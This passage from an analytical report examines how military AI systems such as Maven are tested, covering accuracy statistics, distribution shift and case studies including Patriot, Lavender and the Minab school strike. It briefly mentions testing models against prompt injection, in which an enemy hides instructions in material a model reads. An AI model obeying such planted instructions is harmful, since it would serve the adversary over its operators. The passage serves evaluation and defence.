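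The boundaries between the levels are also easy to cross. An intelligence tool that passes a 15-day review may supply the location that a targeting officer later attacks. A language model can summarise a document and help plan an operation in the same conversation. The Pentagon would have to certify uses rather than models, and stop people from using a model for work it had not been cleared to do.

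### Testing after every update

Schmidt and Guertin want the Pentagon to copy commercial software companies, which test each change as they make it. Every code change would trigger automated security scans and regression tests, which check that existing features still work. A small group of troops would then try the new version under jamming or in bad weather, and could go back to the old one. ARI's example is Kessel Run, an Air Force software team that combined development, security and operations and delivered war-planning software within months. Kessel Run shows that frequent updates and security checks can coexist, though planning software is easier to check than a system that identifies targets.

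Automated tests are good at catching known faults that recur but less good at finding new ones, and a language model can fail in ways that nobody has thought to test. Some checks also remain slow. Schmidt and Guertin describe a Navy project, Overmatch, that sent out a new capability quickly over the air but took much longer to establish that it worked with other systems at scale. Continuous testing can make a later field trial smaller, but the Pentagon would still need to decide which updates are important enough to require one.

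### Digital twins

A digital twin is a detailed software model of a real system, which engineers keep up to date with data from the original. Testers can use one to run thousands of simulated battles, including some that would be too dangerous or expensive to stage. But it is difficult to prove that the simulation is accurate. If it leaves out a kind of jamming that the enemy uses, a drone that does well in every simulated battle may still fail in combat.

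The simulator for the F-35 fighter shows both the value of the method and the work involved. The Pentagon abandoned the original design and started again. The second version worked and allowed the aircraft to enter full-rate production, but by the time it was ready, the manufacturer had built more than 1,000 aircraft. Schmidt and Guertin report that the faults found in operational testing could be corrected, but cost more to fix than they would have earlier. RAND similarly found in 2004 that simulation reduced the risk of live tests and often shortened them, but in many programmes was not mature enough to replace them. A digital twin of an AI system is therefore most useful if developers start building it alongside the system and regularly check its predictions in live trials.

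### Independent test centres

Kane and Chaudhry object that the Pentagon relies on AI companies to assess their own products. They want Congress to fund independent testing at universities and federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. The centres would compare a model's ability to recognise targets with that of human analysts, using classified data from real operations. They would also test for invented answers and for prompt injection, in which an enemy hides instructions in material that the model reads. They would measure how carefully operators check a model's output when working at wartime speed. They would repeat all these tests for each new version of the model.

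This proposal is the most complete, because it covers the model, the enemy and the operator, but it would also need the most staff. Kane and Chaudhry concede that methods and standards for such tests barely exist. If a centre took six months to test each version, suppliers would replace models before it had finished testing them. It would probably need a short set of tests for every update and a longer one for major changes.

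ARI would require a reliability certificate before deployment, similar to the Federal Aviation Administration's certificates for civil aircraft. But RAND's study found that the civil certificate alone did not show that an aircraft met most military performance specifications. An AI certificate could have the same weakness if it certified a product in general rather than for a particular military job.

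### Faster security approval

Before software can run on a military network, officials must grant an "authority to operate", which certifies that the software is secure enough. Courtney reports that this routinely takes three to six months or longer. Kane and Chaudhry say it can take as long as 12 to 18 months, and cite a mid-2026 survey in which no Pentagon decision-maker reported waiting less than six months.

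Supporters of speed have a good case against this delay, but not against testing whether AI works. A security review checks whether software would endanger the network, not how often a model mistakes a civilian lorry for a missile launcher. Kane and Chaudhry would therefore give fast-changing models provisional approval and monitor them continuously, while separately checking what each model can do. A model would stay out of targeting until its accuracy had been proved against human analysts, however quickly it passed the security review.

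Courtney worries about separating the two checks, because a model could perform well in ordinary trials and still be easy for an enemy to manipulate. He would make simulated attacks a compulsory part of performance testing. This is compatible with Kane and Chaudhry's plan, since their test centres would also attack the models. But the order of the reforms matters, because officials can speed up security approvals by changing a procedure, while a capability check needs specialists whom the Pentagon has yet to hire. If the faster approvals come first, new models will reach targeting staff sooner with no better evidence that they work.

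## How accuracy and reliability are measured

Kane and Chaudhry want proof of a model's accuracy before a targeting cell uses it. Accuracy tests produce a few percentages, and how well these predict the model's performance depends on what the testers counted, how many cases they tried and how closely those cases resembled combat.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

A detector that searches for missile launchers can flag a launcher (a true positive) or flag something else (a false positive, or false alarm). It can also overlook a launcher (a false negative, or miss) or correctly ignore something else (a true negative). Testers combine these counts into two measures:

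- recall = launchers flagged ÷ all launchers present
- precision = launchers flagged ÷ everything flagged

Low recall means that the detector misses many launchers. Low precision means that many of its alarms are false.

Suppose drone footage contains 1,000 objects, of which 10 are launchers. A detector flags 90% of the launchers and wrongly flags 5% of everything else. It finds 9 launchers, misses 1 and raises about 50 false alarms (5% of 990). Only 9 of its 59 or so alarms are right, so its precision is about 15%. Its overall accuracy is 95%, because it also correctly ignores about 940 objects. A detector that never flagged anything would be 99% accurate. *Do You See What I See?* (2022), which concerns software that screens online content, makes the same objection to claims of "99.9% accuracy", because a program can reach that score by labelling everything harmless if terrorist propaganda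 is rare enough.

Precision is so low here because launchers make up a small share of all the objects, which statisticians call a low base rate. If 500 of the 1,000 objects were launchers, the same detector would raise 450 correct alarms and 25 false ones, for a precision of 95%. Testers often need to fill a test set with launchers to get enough examples, but crews searching an area with few launchers will then get much lower precision than the test suggested. In the original example, perfect recall, with all 10 launchers caught, would raise precision only to 17%, while cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.5% would raise it to about 65%.

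Objects that resemble the target cause many false alarms. *Deep Learning for Recognizing Mobile Targets in Satellite Imagery* (2020) describes an excavator detector with 89% accuracy and 81% precision. Many of its false alarms were ground graders, another kind of construction machine. The researchers found this by looking at the detector's mistakes, since the overall score could not have revealed it. When they retrained the detector to treat graders as a separate class, precision rose to 91%.

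Misses also have different causes. *Assessment of Faster R-CNN in Man-Machine collaborative search* (2019) compares how people and software search images for armed individuals. It separates search errors, in which a person never looks at the target, from recognition errors, in which the person looks at it but mistakes it for a friend. More time might reduce search errors, but reducing recognition errors takes better training or sharper images.

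Software usually gives each possible target a confidence score and raises an alarm only if the score is above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more targets but usually adds false alarms. A supplier can therefore raise recall and lower precision, or the reverse, by changing the threshold without improving the model. Buyers need to see both figures for the same threshold.

Testers also need to check the software's confidence scores. A commander's rule of striking only when the score is above 90% works only if the software is calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the objects it scores at 90% are launchers. Testers can check this by grouping detections by score and counting how many in each group were right. But if a detector was calibrated on images where half the objects are launchers, its scores will be far too high where only one in a hundred is.

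### How many trials are enough

Suppose a drone's guidance works on any given flight with probability R. The probability that it works on n flights in a row is R multiplied by itself n times, or Rⁿ. To claim a reliability of at least R with 95% confidence, testers need a run of successes so long that a drone with reliability R would have only a 5% chance of achieving it:

Rⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(R)

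Rounding up gives the number of flights without a failure. The number rises if testers allow for one failure:

| Reliability to show | Flights needed with no failures | Flights needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

At 95% confidence, a drone that falls short of the target would pass the test at most one time in 20. The number of flights in the middle column is roughly 3 divided by the acceptable failure rate, so testing for a rate of 1 in 100 takes about 300 flights.

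Cheap weapons are much easier to test this thoroughly. Destroying 299 drones in test flights costs about $300,000 if each drone costs $1,000. Firing 299 interceptor missiles at $4 million each would cost about $1.2 billion, so testers of expensive missiles have to rely heavily on simulation and tests of individual parts.

The formula assumes that the flights are independent and resemble those in war. A team that flies 299 times over one desert in a sunny week learns very little about how the system performs in rain. Covering four kinds of weather and three kinds of terrain, with and without jamming, requires testing 24 combinations. Showing 90% reliability in every one would take 696 flights without a failure, and showing 99% would take 7,176. In practice, testers have to decide which combinations matter most and accept weaker evidence about the others.

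### Updates and chains of errors

A test result applies only to the version of a model that was tested. Retraining changes the numbers inside a model that determine its outputs, so an update meant to improve performance in snow can worsen performance in a desert. Steckler cites researchers who call this a "seesaw effect". In one case, training autonomous vehicles on crash data made them swerve so aggressively that they crashed more often.

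At 20 test flights a day, 299 flights take 15 days and 2,995 take 150 days. By the end of the longer test, the supplier may well have replaced the model. Testers can reuse old results if they have good reason to think that an update did not affect what they tested, for example because it only changed the colours on an operator's map. They have much less reason to reuse them when the supplier has retrained the model.

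Updates can also make a poor result out of date. In one of Maven's first trials in the Middle East, in 2017, software labelled objects in video from a small drone. According to a report carried by UAS Vision, the software was right about 60% of the time after a few days, and about 80% after just over a week and a handful of updates.

Errors accumulate when one step depends on another. Suppose a strike requires software to find a vehicle, identify it, work out its location, choose a weapon and guide that weapon, and each step works 95% of the time. All five steps will work about 77% of the time (0.95⁵). To reach 95% overall, each step would have to work about 99% of the time. An AI agent that is 95% reliable at each step would complete a 20-step task only about 36% of the time.

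If a person checked one of the five steps and caught four-fifths of its errors, that step's reliability would rise to 99%, but the whole chain's would rise only to 81%. Multiplying the steps' success rates also assumes that they fail independently. If smoke caused every failure, all five steps would fail together, and the chain could work 95% of the time overall but fail whenever there was smoke.

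Testers need to run the whole chain as well as its parts, preferably while someone tries to disrupt it. Schmidt and Guertin describe how troops found that an AI guidance system failed under electronic jamming.

### From desert to snow

Maven provides the best-known military example of distribution shift. Much of its early training video came from drones over the Middle East. Manson told The Wire China that accuracy fell to 30% or lower when American forces used the algorithms in the Philippines, where the objects were different and the background was mostly green. In Ukraine, with its snow and tanks, detection scores fell to between 10% and 30% before retraining began to raise them. The algorithms also could not tell an intact tank from one with its turret blown off, so they were no use for assessing strike damage.

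The recovery shows that engineers can correct this kind of failure, but a force may not have time to do so at the start of a war. It would need images of the right terrain and enemy equipment beforehand.

A model learns whatever patterns help it tell apart the objects in its training images. If all the tanks in those images stand on sand, the model may treat sand as part of what a tank looks like. A test with other images from the same desert would not reveal the mistake, because those tanks stand on sand too.

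*A Search and Detection Autonomous Drone System* (2022) shows the effect of weather on a smaller scale. The researchers built software to find people in snow, then added digital falling snowflakes to the test images. A simple neural network's accuracy fell from 73% to 58%. A ResNet, a more capable design, fell only from 94% to 90%, but that still raised its error rate from 6% to 10%. The test was fairly mild because it did not simulate ice on the lens or a shaking drone.

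The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which took over Maven's computer vision work, has responded by building many models. Its director at the time, Frank Whitworth, said they "can be tailored to different situations", according to GovCIO's *NGA Eyes Multimodal AI in Next Phase of Geospatial Analysis*. This should help where the situation is clear, but each model needs its own tests, and someone has to choose the right one. For example, the winter and summer models might both perform poorly during a thaw that leaves patches of snow on mud.

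The same problem affects preparations for a war at sea. In 2023 the Maven team began a major effort to collect images of Chinese vessels, and later showed General Caine an algorithm recognising a Chinese destroyer. Manson reports that accuracy still falls short of what anyone would want. On a drone boat with a single camera, a drop of sea spray can interrupt tracking. The demonstration did not measure how often the algorithm would recognise a destroyer from a small boat in rough water.

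### Deliberate deception

Deception is harder to test for than bad weather because an enemy chooses it to defeat the system, as Marines did when they hid from an AI camera in cardboard boxes and pretended to be trees. Suppose a detector fails on one view of a vehicle in every 1,000. Testers using random views would put its reliability at 99.9%. An enemy who discovers the bad view can present it every time and make the detector fail every time, and no number of random trials can rule this out.

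Hiding weapons mainly lowers a detector's recall, while decoys lower its precision. Steckler reports that Russian and Ukrainian forces use inflatable and plywood copies of weapons, fake bunkers, smokescreens and cloaks that hide body heat. Suppose the enemy adds 90 inflatable launchers to the 1,000 objects in the earlier example, and the detector flags them as often as real ones. The detector raises 81 more false alarms, and its precision falls from 15% to about 6%. A force that attacked every alarm would use nine times as many weapons on the inflatable launchers as on the real ones.

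Human analysts fall for decoys too, so a detector that fails such a test may still be better than a human analyst. A fair comparison gives the analyst and the detector the same images and the same chance to ask for another view. People may have an advantage with a disguise they have never seen, because they can use general knowledge, such as the fact that trees don't move from place to place.

### Smaller computers

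Testers also need to know which computer will run the model. Engineers often have to shrink a model to run it on a small drone, so a laboratory score for the full model doesn't measure how well the drone's version performs. Engineers may, for instance, remove some of the model's parameters (the numbers it learned in training), store them less precisely or feed it smaller images, in which a distant vehicle may cover only a few pixels. These changes help explain the roughly 30% loss in performance that Steckler reports.

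Slow processing can be as harmful as poor accuracy. If a drone flies at 20 metres a second and its computer takes half a second to process an image, it travels 10 metres between results. Models that reason about images take much longer, and Steckler judges them far too slow for the battlefield. Extra sensors can help a drone navigate, but they add weight and use power. A useful test therefore measures how often the drone makes the right decision in time, using the hardware it will carry.

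### Maven against human analysts

The main public comparison between Maven and people comes from evaluations by the 18th Airborne Corps. As of 2024, Maven correctly identified objects 60% of the time and human analysts 84%, according to Kane and Chaudhry. The Kyiv Independent traces the figures to Bloomberg and describes the task more narrowly, as identifying a tank in various kinds of imagery. It adds that Maven's score fell to 30% in snow.

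The 24-point gap is hard to interpret without knowing how the test was designed. Kane and Chaudhry do not give the number of images, the time each analyst had or the number of false alarms. Chance would be a very unlikely explanation for the gap if soldiers and software each examined 100 images, but a plausible one if they each examined only 20. If 60% and 84% are recall figures, as The Kyiv Independent's wording suggests, they do not account for false alarms.

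Human performance is also hard to measure. Manson told The Wire China that the Maven team struggled to assess its algorithms partly because it had no human baseline. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a textbook on machine learning, describes three experiments on the same set of handwritten digits that found human error rates of 2.5%, 1.51% and 2.37%. The usual figure for human error on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, was 5.1%. A more careful study later found that the best human labeller had an error rate below 1% on 590 of the 1,000 classes, much lower than that of the best models on the same classes. The 84% figure may likewise reflect how much time, training and practice the corps gave its analysts.

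Maven's developers also objected that the comparison was unfair, because algorithms can search far more territory than people can. The Modern War Institute (2026), part of the US military academy at West Point, similarly finds that algorithms can outdo people in scale but not necessarily in accuracy. If 1,000 tanks are spread evenly across a set of satellite images, analysts who have time to examine a tenth of the images, with a recall of 84%, find 84 tanks. Software that searches every image with a recall of 60% finds 600, along with false alarms that analysts have to reject.

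Even a detector with poor precision can be useful if people can check its alarms quickly. Kraus reports that more than half of Maven's early detections in Somalia were wrong, but during one raid an algorithm detected a person hiding in bushes whom every human screener had missed. The most useful test would compare analysts with and without Maven over the same number of hours.

The 2024 figures predate the war with Iran, and suppliers have since had two years to improve the models. In August 2026 Kane and Chaudhry knew of no newer public figures, and they found that the Pentagon had no independent benchmark to show whether the gap had closed, widened or reversed. Maven has continued to spread anyway, and in October the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands, according to *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026).

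Officials have mostly published figures on speed. In May 2025, according to Breaking Defense (2025), Whitworth said that one targeting cell had cut its work from hours to minutes in an exercise. NGA has also started to accredit AI models, a process that NGA (2024) described as an evaluation of how a programme develops and tests them. By 2025 it had accredited two, one of them in Maven, according to MeriTalk. Sound methods make accuracy scores more credible, but outsiders still need to see those scores to judge how well a model performs.

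### What each kind of test can show

The easiest test uses held-out data, which are images that developers kept out of training. Testers can run the model on thousands of these images in minutes and repeat the test after every update, so it works well for comparing two versions of a model. The score is misleadingly high if frames from the same video end up in both the training set and the test set, because the model has then trained on images nearly identical to the ones in the test.

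Wrong labels also distort the result. If 5% of the labels in a test are wrong, even a perfect model will score about 95%. Maven's first labellers, volunteers from the military services, were inconsistent and sometimes scrawled expletives on the images when they got fed up. NGA now has a $700 million contract for labelling alone.

Testers can learn more from held-out images by altering them. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (2022) proposes that a vision system should still work after any change to an image that would not trouble a person. In one test, a model was 99.5% accurate across all the images with altered brightness. Within the range of changes that people could handle, however, it was only 97.8% accurate. The requirement was 99.6%, so the model made about six times as many errors as allowed. This method can reveal weaknesses that an average hides, but only for the kinds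 of change that testers think to try.

Simulation makes long runs of trials affordable, but 2,995 simulated flights without a failure show 99.9% reliability only inside the simulator. Schmidt and Guertin cite a study by the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory body, which found that physical testing may be impossible for some new technologies. Where live trials are possible, a simulator that correctly predicts when a drone will miss is more trustworthy than one that engineers adjusted afterwards to match the results.

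A red team can prove that a weakness exists with one successful attack, but its results cannot show how often a system would fail in ordinary use, because its members choose the attacks most likely to work. If they find nothing, the system may be robust, or they may have lacked time or imagination. Recording how much effort each successful attack took helps, because a system that can be defeated with a simple object such as a cardboard box has a more serious problem than one that fails only after specialists have studied its code for six months.

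Field exercises add real crews, radios and weather, and can reveal problems that tests on still images would miss. In Somalia, Maven's software assessed each frame of video separately, so its markings flickered on and off. Analysts soon stopped using the software, according to Hendrix's interview with Manson. A detector that finds a person in 80% of frames may seem good, but in video with 30 frames a second it misses that person in an average of six frames every second.

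Testers in an exercise also know where they put every vehicle, so they can count the ones the software misses, which is rarely possible in war. The weakness of exercises is that they are small. If the software finds all 30 target vehicles in an exercise, the result shows only that its recall is likely to be at least about 90%. Schmidt and Guertin note that large exercises involving several services are expensive and difficult to organise, and that officials often cut them to save time or money.

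A force can monitor a system's accuracy during a war by recording each alarm, what analysts decided and what later intelligence revealed, then watching for a fall in precision when the weather or the enemy's tactics change. An analyst's approval is not enough to show that the software was right, because both could be wrong. Kane and Chaudhry conclude that nobody can say how many of Maven's identifications were correct during the war with Iran.

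Outsiders sometimes use civilian harm to judge the software's accuracy. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) found no evidence that early military AI reduced harm in Somalia. Harm figures matter in their own right, but they also depend on how many strikes commanders order and where, so they cannot measure the software's accuracy alone.

Missed targets are the hardest errors to monitor because nobody receives an alarm about them. A force can estimate how common they are by having analysts examine a random sample of images in which the software found nothing. If the analysts found no missed targets in 299 such images, the formula used for test flights would give 95% confidence that the software misses something in fewer than 1% of the images it reports as empty. The analysts would have to find time for this during a war, and the estimate would be too low if they missed the same targets as the software.

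## What happened when systems were fielded early

Militaries rushed weapons into service well before modern AI, with mixed results. Some systems failed in combat after years of testing, while others failed during tests, where failures do the least harm. A few went to war within months and seem to have done well. These cases help settle the argument over testing only if analysts can tell afterwards whether a practical trial would have found the fault.

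### Patriot's friendly fire

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. Kane and Chaudhry cite the shootdowns as a warning about automated systems whose faults nobody has identified. The batteries worked in a largely automatic mode, so crews learned to trust their output. When the system's assumptions no longer held, the crews had no way to question the sensor data.

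Patriot was a mature system when it shot down the Tornado, so haste is a poor explanation for the error. A British inquiry found that Patriot's software had wrongly classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The settings for recognising such missiles covered types from around the world, though they could have been limited to the threat from Iraq. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed, some of the battery's communications gear had not arrived, and the crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

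The Defense Science Board reported in 2005 that Patriot's electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft had worked badly in the war and in many training exercises before it. This was one of Patriot's main weaknesses, and nobody had fixed it after the exercises exposed it.

The board also noted that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties among some 60 Patriot units, so the batteries may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. If there were two million such observations, two shootdowns would mean an error rate of one in a million. To show with 95% confidence that the rate was that low, testers would need about three million observations without a mistake, more than any exercise could provide. A smaller trial could still have been useful if it had given crews false alarms and recorded how often they fired, since the British inquiry found that their training had neglected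 false alarms.

### Six misses for THAAD

THAAD, which intercepts ballistic missiles near the end of their flight, is a much better example of haste. In the 1990s the Army wanted 40 prototype interceptors that it could use in an emergency before the final design was ready. To meet that goal, managers compressed the flight-test schedule and did too little ground testing. THAAD then missed its target six times in a row between December 1995 and March 1999.

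The flight failures had various causes, and many were defects in ordinary components. In 1998 a panel led by Larry Welch, a retired Air Force general, called the approach a "rush to failure". More ground testing would probably have caught many of the defects for much less than the price of a flight.

THAAD's six misses in a row gave 95% confidence that its chance of a hit was below about 39%, because a missile with a 39% chance would miss six times running only about 5% of the time (0.61⁶ ≈ 0.05). THAAD hit its target twice in the summer of 1999, and the Pentagon moved it to the next stage of development. Those two hits were weak evidence, because even a missile with a 22% chance of a hit would succeed twice in a row about one time in 20.

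Engineers redesigned the interceptor and did not resume flight tests until 2005. The new version did well, and the Army activated its first battery in 2008. The engineers learned something from the failed flights, but the rush doesn't seem to have saved any time. Because the failures came before fielding, they led to extra spending and delay rather than deaths.

### Switchblade meets Russian jamming

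The Switchblade is a small American drone that circles until its operator finds a target, then dives into it and explodes. American troops had used it in Afghanistan, where the enemy had little ability to jam it. When the United States sent hundreds to Ukraine in 2022, the Russian army could jam both satellite navigation and the radio link to the operator.

Steckler reports that the Switchblade drone struggled in Ukraine, and that many Ukrainian fighters criticised American systems generally. The Switchblade had been used in combat before, but in a war where it met almost no electronic attack. Trials under Russian-style jamming would probably have exposed its vulnerability, but they would have been less useful for predicting how Russia would jam drones a year later.

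The Switchblade's price made the problem worse. Steckler puts it at roughly $100,000, which would buy at least 100 of the attack drones most common in Ukraine. If 10–20% of those drones reach their targets without AI assistance, the same money gets 10 to 20 drones to their targets, compared with at most one Switchblade. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the larger Switchblade, which flies further and carries a warhead made for armoured vehicles.

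Some American companies did better once they began developing and testing their drones at the front. Steckler notes that Eric Schmidt's firms now make interceptors, fixed-wing attack drones and quadcopters that have flown thousands of missions in Ukraine. These drones use AI in much the same ways as Ukrainian designs.

### Replicator's missing thousands

In 2023 the Biden administration started Replicator, a programme to give American forces "multiple thousands" of autonomous systems cheap enough to lose in combat within 18 to 24 months. By the deadline in August 2025 it had delivered only hundreds, most of them Switchblade drones.

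Lack of money does not seem to explain the shortfall. At $100,000 each, 2,000 Switchblades would cost $200 million, and the Pentagon put about $500 million into Replicator in fiscal year 2024 alone. Two officials who worked on the programme told Steckler that bureaucracy was to blame. Replicator had no budget line of its own, because Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defence secretary, thought it could move faster by using the military services' existing funds. But the services then insisted on their usual contracts. A committee from the services chose the drones, and two offices managed the Switchblade, one responsible for the aircraft and the other for its munition.

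The two officials had an interest in blaming the process rather than their own work, but the split between offices is a plausible cause of delay. Longer testing would not have solved these problems, though it might have improved the choice of drone. Even there, the committee already had evidence from Ukraine about how the Switchblade performed against jamming. Replicator is mainly an example of a military setting a deadline without changing how it buys equipment.

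### Drone boats that failed in trials

Reuters reported in August 2025 on two accidents involving the Navy's autonomous boats. During a test off California, a Saronic boat stalled. While officials tried to fix a software fault, a second boat, made by BlackSea Technologies, hit it from the side and flew over its deck. Weeks earlier, another BlackSea boat had suddenly accelerated while a support boat was towing it. The support boat capsized and threw its captain into the sea, though rescuers soon reached him.

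According to Reuters, both accidents involved human error as well as software failures, including poor communication between the boats' onboard systems and separately supplied autonomy software. The Pentagon paused a nearly $20 million contract with L3Harris, one of the software suppliers.

These accidents are evidence that trials work, since the Navy found the faults before using the boats against an enemy. But the Navy hurried the buying. It had already committed at least $160 million to BlackSea, which was building dozens of boats a month. Engineers can fix a software fault in the boats already built with an update, but they would have to modify every boat to fix a fault in the hull or engine. Testing both suppliers' software together on one boat, at low speed in a harbour, would probably have found some of the communication problems sooner and more safely.

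### The Army network memo

The Army's Next Generation Command and Control system is meant to give commanders data from many sensors and units on one network. In July 2025 Anduril won a contract of about $100 million to build a prototype, with partners including Palantir and Microsoft. On 5 September the Army's chief technology officer described the prototype as "very high risk" in an internal memo. Breaking Defense and Reuters reported on the memo in October.

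The memo warned that the Army could not control which users saw which data, track what they did, or verify that the software was secure. An enemy might gain lasting access without anyone noticing. Some outside applications on the network had not gone through the Army's security assessment, and reviewers had found hundreds of vulnerabilities in several of them.

Army officials replied that they had dealt with the problems within weeks, and Anduril called the memo outdated. They may well be right, because the network was still a prototype and no enemy is known to have exploited the flaws. Here, too, checking revealed the problems. Reviewing each application's security before connecting it would have caught the listed vulnerabilities, but engineers would have waited longer to learn whether soldiers found the network useful. A compromise would have been to try the network with invented data,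 which an intruder could not have used.

### Fire Scout's long wait

The MQ-8C Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, shows what can go wrong when fielding is slow. It made its first regular deployment in December 2021, about a decade after the urgent request that led to it. The Navy, which had assessed the helicopter for six years, gave it up in 2024.

The Navy had meant the helicopter mainly for littoral combat ships and began retiring many of those early, so testing was not the only reason the program ended. Faster testing would have given crews more years of use. The Navy might also have learned sooner that it didn't need the helicopter, which would have saved money. Neither benefit depends on finding more faults, so the useful reform would have been an early deadline for deciding whether to continue.

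### LUCAS and the front-line workshops

LUCAS is an American one-way attack drone that costs about $35,000 and is made by SpektreWorks, a small company in Arizona. It resembles the Iranian Shahed, which Russia has used heavily against Ukraine. American forces sent a squadron of the drones to the Middle East in December 2025 and first used them in combat in the war with Iran, within a year of the contract.

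That is extremely fast by American standards, but SpektreWorks had already made a similar aircraft as a practice target that imitated the Shahed, and Iran and Russia had shown that the basic design worked. Most of the uncertainty that years of testing might have removed was therefore gone before the contract. The programme succeeded in moving quickly, and the LUCAS drones presumably performed well, but the US military has not published how many reached their targets.

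The evidence for front-line improvement in Ukraine is better, because units see which drones hit and adjust the rest. Steckler says crews lowered the resolution of the images sent between drone and pilot to make detection by the enemy harder. They also added automatic target recognition and navigation without GPS. Ukraine's quick approval process allows such changes to spread but doesn't guarantee that each one is an improvement. Oleksandr Syrskyi, then commander-in-chief, said in August 2025 that AI was in use "virtually everywhere" but could make mistakes.

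Leaders were sometimes slower than the troops to accept new weapons. The defence analyst Olena Kryzhanivska told Steckler that senior Ukrainians resisted fibre-optic drones, as they had resisted small attack drones, because the drones seemed low-tech. Russia gained an early advantage in the meantime. A longer formal test might have strengthened this resistance, because an early fibre-optic drone would probably have scored badly on the qualities officers were used to valuing, such as range and speed.

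### Lavender and the 20-second review

Targeting systems are harder to judge, because the people who know most about their errors have often been killed or cannot prove them. The best-known case is Lavender, software that Israel used in Gaza. In April 2024, the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine, citing interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, reported that Lavender had flagged some 37,000 people as suspected militants. According to the investigation, officers estimated that about 10% of its identifications were wrong, and reviewers spent about 20 seconds on each person before approving an attack.

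The Israeli military disputed this account. It said it did not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described the software as a database for cross-checking intelligence, not a list of people it could attack, and said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently. Kane and Chaudhry note that Israel disputes parts of the report. Both sides agree that the software existed and that analysts used it, but they disagree mainly about how much human checking followed.

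If the reported figures are right, about 3,700 of the people flagged were not militants. Israel did not necessarily attack all of them, since there were more people on the list than strikes against them. The 10% figure covers only false alarms, not militants the software missed.

According to +972, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred of Lavender's identifications by hand and found about 90% to be right. The army then approved the system's wide use about two weeks into the war. With a sample of 300, the true error rate would probably lie between about 7% and 13%, or roughly 2,500 to 5,000 people on the full list. A bigger sample would have narrowed that range, but on this account the officers already had enough test evidence to know that thousands of identifications were likely to be wrong, and they decided that the error rate was acceptable.

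A proper review would have been possible. Checking 37,000 people takes about 206 hours of work at 20 seconds each, or about 6,200 hours at ten minutes each, and 100 analysts could finish the longer review in eight working days. More time would have helped only if the analysts had independent information and permission to reject what the software proposed. *Automation bias* suggests that they might have approved many wrong names anyway.

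### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility, and President Trump initially blamed Iran. But Admiral Cooper said in May that the Pentagon's inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile, according to *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026).

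Counts of the dead still conflict. Minab's prosecutor reported 156 dead, including 120 schoolchildren, while investigators working for the United Nations counted 157, including 123 children. In March, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported at least 175. Iranian state media gave another figure, 168, but outlets disagree about what it covers. Naharnet's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026) gives it as the total, whereas Egypt Independent gives it as the number of children and adds 14 adults, for a total of 182.

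The school had once been part of a compound belonging to Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, and American databases still listed it as a military site. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation into how the mistake lasted for years. Walls and separate entrances seem to have cut the school off from the base by 2017. A satellite image from 2018 shows bright paint, a football pitch and playground markings. The school also had a website and appeared on Google Maps.

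One analyst noticed the changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main database used for targeting. In a July 2026 letter to Hegseth, Senator Tim Kaine wrote that the old information reportedly came from the Defense Intelligence Agency (Office of Senator Tim Kaine, 2026).

### Did AI cause the Minab strike?

Early suspicion fell on AI, but in March Albergotti (2026) blamed people instead in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. Former officers and people familiar with the campaign told him that the site had probably come from a list that people had compiled over decades. AI might have prevented the strike, because software can compare old and new satellite images pixel by pixel. Reviewers could have asked for such a comparison, but only if something had first made them suspicious. Consistent with his account, Kane and Chaudhry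 concluded in August that the evidence did not point to a discrete AI error.

The September account is consistent with that finding but adds a role for AI. Officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review told Bloomberg that some staff at US Central Command had relied too heavily on Maven. Analysts had entered the Minab site into the system along with other possible targets, and Maven recommended it as a target for the first day. Some users expected the software to warn them about old or contradictory records, though it is unclear why. Work on target lists that had once taken hours took minutes.

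Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. The company has an interest in protecting its contracts, as the officials do in protecting their command, but their accounts are compatible. The software may have worked as designed while its users relied on it for a check it did not perform. After the strike, Palantir added a feature that re-examines intelligence for inconsistencies, which has reportedly caught some anomalies.

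A test of the whole targeting staff might easily have found this problem, which a test of Maven's object recognition would almost certainly have missed. Testers could have put ten sites with outdated records into a practice target list and counted how many the staff removed. A staff that normally catches half of such errors would miss all ten only about once in 1,000 attempts, so even this small trial would have been informative. But someone would first have had to suspect that users misunderstood the software.

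More reviewers might also have helped. Across the Pentagon, staffing on teams that work to prevent civilian harm had fallen by about 90% to fewer than 20 people, and Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one. None of them reviewed the school before the strike. If a basic check takes ten minutes, ten people could check 1,000 targets in about two working days, while one person would need about 21. In ten minutes, a reviewer could have searched for the school's name or a recent satellite image.

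The UN investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack, and that its failure to verify the target "went beyond mere negligence". No court has tested this finding. The Pentagon's own findings reached Central Command in April, according to Egypt Independent, and an official attributed the delay since then to the need to examine failures that went back years. In October Bloomberg reported a plan to hold the report until after the midterm elections, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). O'Connor (2026) confirmed in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that the report was still unpublished on 26 November, more than three weeks after the vote.

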